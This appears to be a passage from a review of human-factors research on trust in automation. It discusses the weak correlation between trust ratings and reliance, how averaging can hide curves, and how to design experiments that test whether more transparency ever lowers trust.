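If people who trusted automation more also relied on it more, a questionnaire could stand in for a record of their behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both. On average, the correlation across people was low. ("Dependence" is their word for what people do with automation, including following its advice and leaving a task to it.)

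Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), contains an earlier version of the review that lists the individual results. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in reliance. The correlations ranged from −0.23, among 18 people in Lee and Moray's experiment, to 0.71, among six people in Muir and Moray's. Both experiments used simulated pasteurisation plants. With only six people, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value slightly below zero.

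Trust can influence what each operator does even when the correlation between trust and reliance across operators is low. Suppose one operator rates her trust in an aid at 8 out of 10 and follows it 60% of the time, while another rates hers at 5 and follows it 70% of the time. After the aid improves, their ratings rise to 9 and 6, and they follow it 65% and 75% of the time. Each operator relies on the aid more as her trust rises, but the more trusting operator relies on it less than the other both before and after the improvement. The two may use the rating scale differently, or the second may be less confident in her own judgement.

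Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised both trust and reliance, but trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance. A large rise in a questionnaire score may therefore come with a much smaller change in behaviour, at least when reliability changes.

Many of the experiments on transparency measured trust only with a questionnaire, so their results are evidence of how people feel about a system. A higher rating is weak evidence that people will use the system more and no evidence that they will use it better. How operators feel still matters, though. Patton points out that an operator who has to depend on a machine she distrusts may become stressed and may be busy checking it when she needs to attend to something else.

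Compliance is an equally poor measure of trust, as the armour program showed. Patton suggests that monitoring could be a better behavioural measure, since people who trusted automation more tended to look at it less (an average correlation of −0.31). That average comes from three results and leaves out a fourth, in which people had to ask for the extra information instead of glancing at it. Including the fourth weakens the correlation to −0.14.

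### Why an average cannot show a curve

Suppose researchers test low, medium and high transparency and measure trust out of 100. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| | Low | Medium | High | Low to medium | Medium to high | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rises, then falls | 50 | 62 | 52 | +12 | −10 | +1 |
| Trust hardly changes | 50 | 51 | 52 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A meta-analyst who pooled every comparison of "more" with "less" would get about the same answer from both experiments. The middle level always cancels out:

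((medium − low) + (high − medium)) / 2 = (high − low) / 2

A correlation has the same weakness. With three equally spaced levels and groups of equal size, the slope of the best-fitting straight line depends only on the first and last levels. Atf and Lewis's positive correlation could therefore occur whether trust rises steadily, levels off or falls somewhat at the highest level.

This problem affects Rajabiyazdi's ten studies. She grouped experiments that compared one type of information with none, a second type added to the first, a third added to the first two, and so on. If the first addition usually helps and the third usually harms, their average could be close to zero. Her result could therefore reflect either that pattern or transparency having no effect. This may be another reason why it differs from Sargent's.

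Averaging across people can hide a pattern in the same way. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) describes an experiment in which more transparency improved the accuracy of automation use only among people who were better at controlling their attention. If those people keep improving as a display shows more information while others get worse, the average may barely change.

Testing more levels of explanation doesn't by itself show how trust changes with the amount of explanation, because the levels may also differ in kind. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people made simulated loan decisions with one of four levels of explanation. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 2.98 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that gave context and 4.22 with an interactive one. Trust rose at every step, but an interactive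 explanation differs from a basic one in kind as well as amount. The same problem limits what Kizilcec's three messages and Wright's three can show about the shape of the curve.

### How to establish a reversal

A researcher could vary the amount of one kind of information. For example, an aid might choose between vehicles by scoring each on eight factors. One group of operators would see only its recommendation. Other groups would also see the two most important factors, the four most important, or all eight, in the same kind of chart. Another group would see the four most important factors plus four irrelevant entries of the same size, to test whether clutter alone does harm. Each person would use only one display, so that practice with one could not affect the results of another.

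The researcher then has to test for a bend. A common method is to fit the curve

trust = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²

where *x* is the level of transparency. If *c* is negative, the curve bends downwards. But *c* is also negative when returns merely diminish. Suppose trust is 50, 62 and 64 at levels 0, 1 and 2. The curve through these points is 50 + 17*x* − 5*x*², which peaks at level 1.7 and then falls. Yet trust rose at both of the steps that the researcher measured, so the fall exists only in the formula.

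Testing each step separately avoids this mistake and doesn't require the levels to be evenly spaced. Establishing a reversal requires a significant rise up to some level and a significant fall after it. The researcher should also name the expected peak in advance, or find it with one group of people and test it with another. Otherwise she may pick a level whose average was high by luck, and the next level will tend to look worse even if the two don't really differ.

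Most of these experiments have had too few people to reliably detect a fall of half a standard deviation. An 80% chance of detecting one requires about 63 people at each of the two levels. With 20 at each, as in the convoy experiments, the chance is only about one in three.

Trust ratings alone would not show whether a reversal was harmful, so the researcher also needs to record how operators respond to good and bad advice. If the aid is right 75% of the time, each operator would receive 45 good recommendations and 15 bad ones out of 60. The same fall in trust could be harmful or not, depending on which recommendations the operator rejected.

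| Change from four factors to eight | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust falls | No change | More | Operators have become better at catching errors |
| Trust falls | Less | No change | Operators have lost confidence without judging better |
| Trust rises | No change | Less | Operators have become too trusting |

Only the last two would be reasons to keep the shorter display. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with a more reliable aid and a less reliable one, to see whether the display lowers trust in both or only in the less reliable one, where lower trust is justified.
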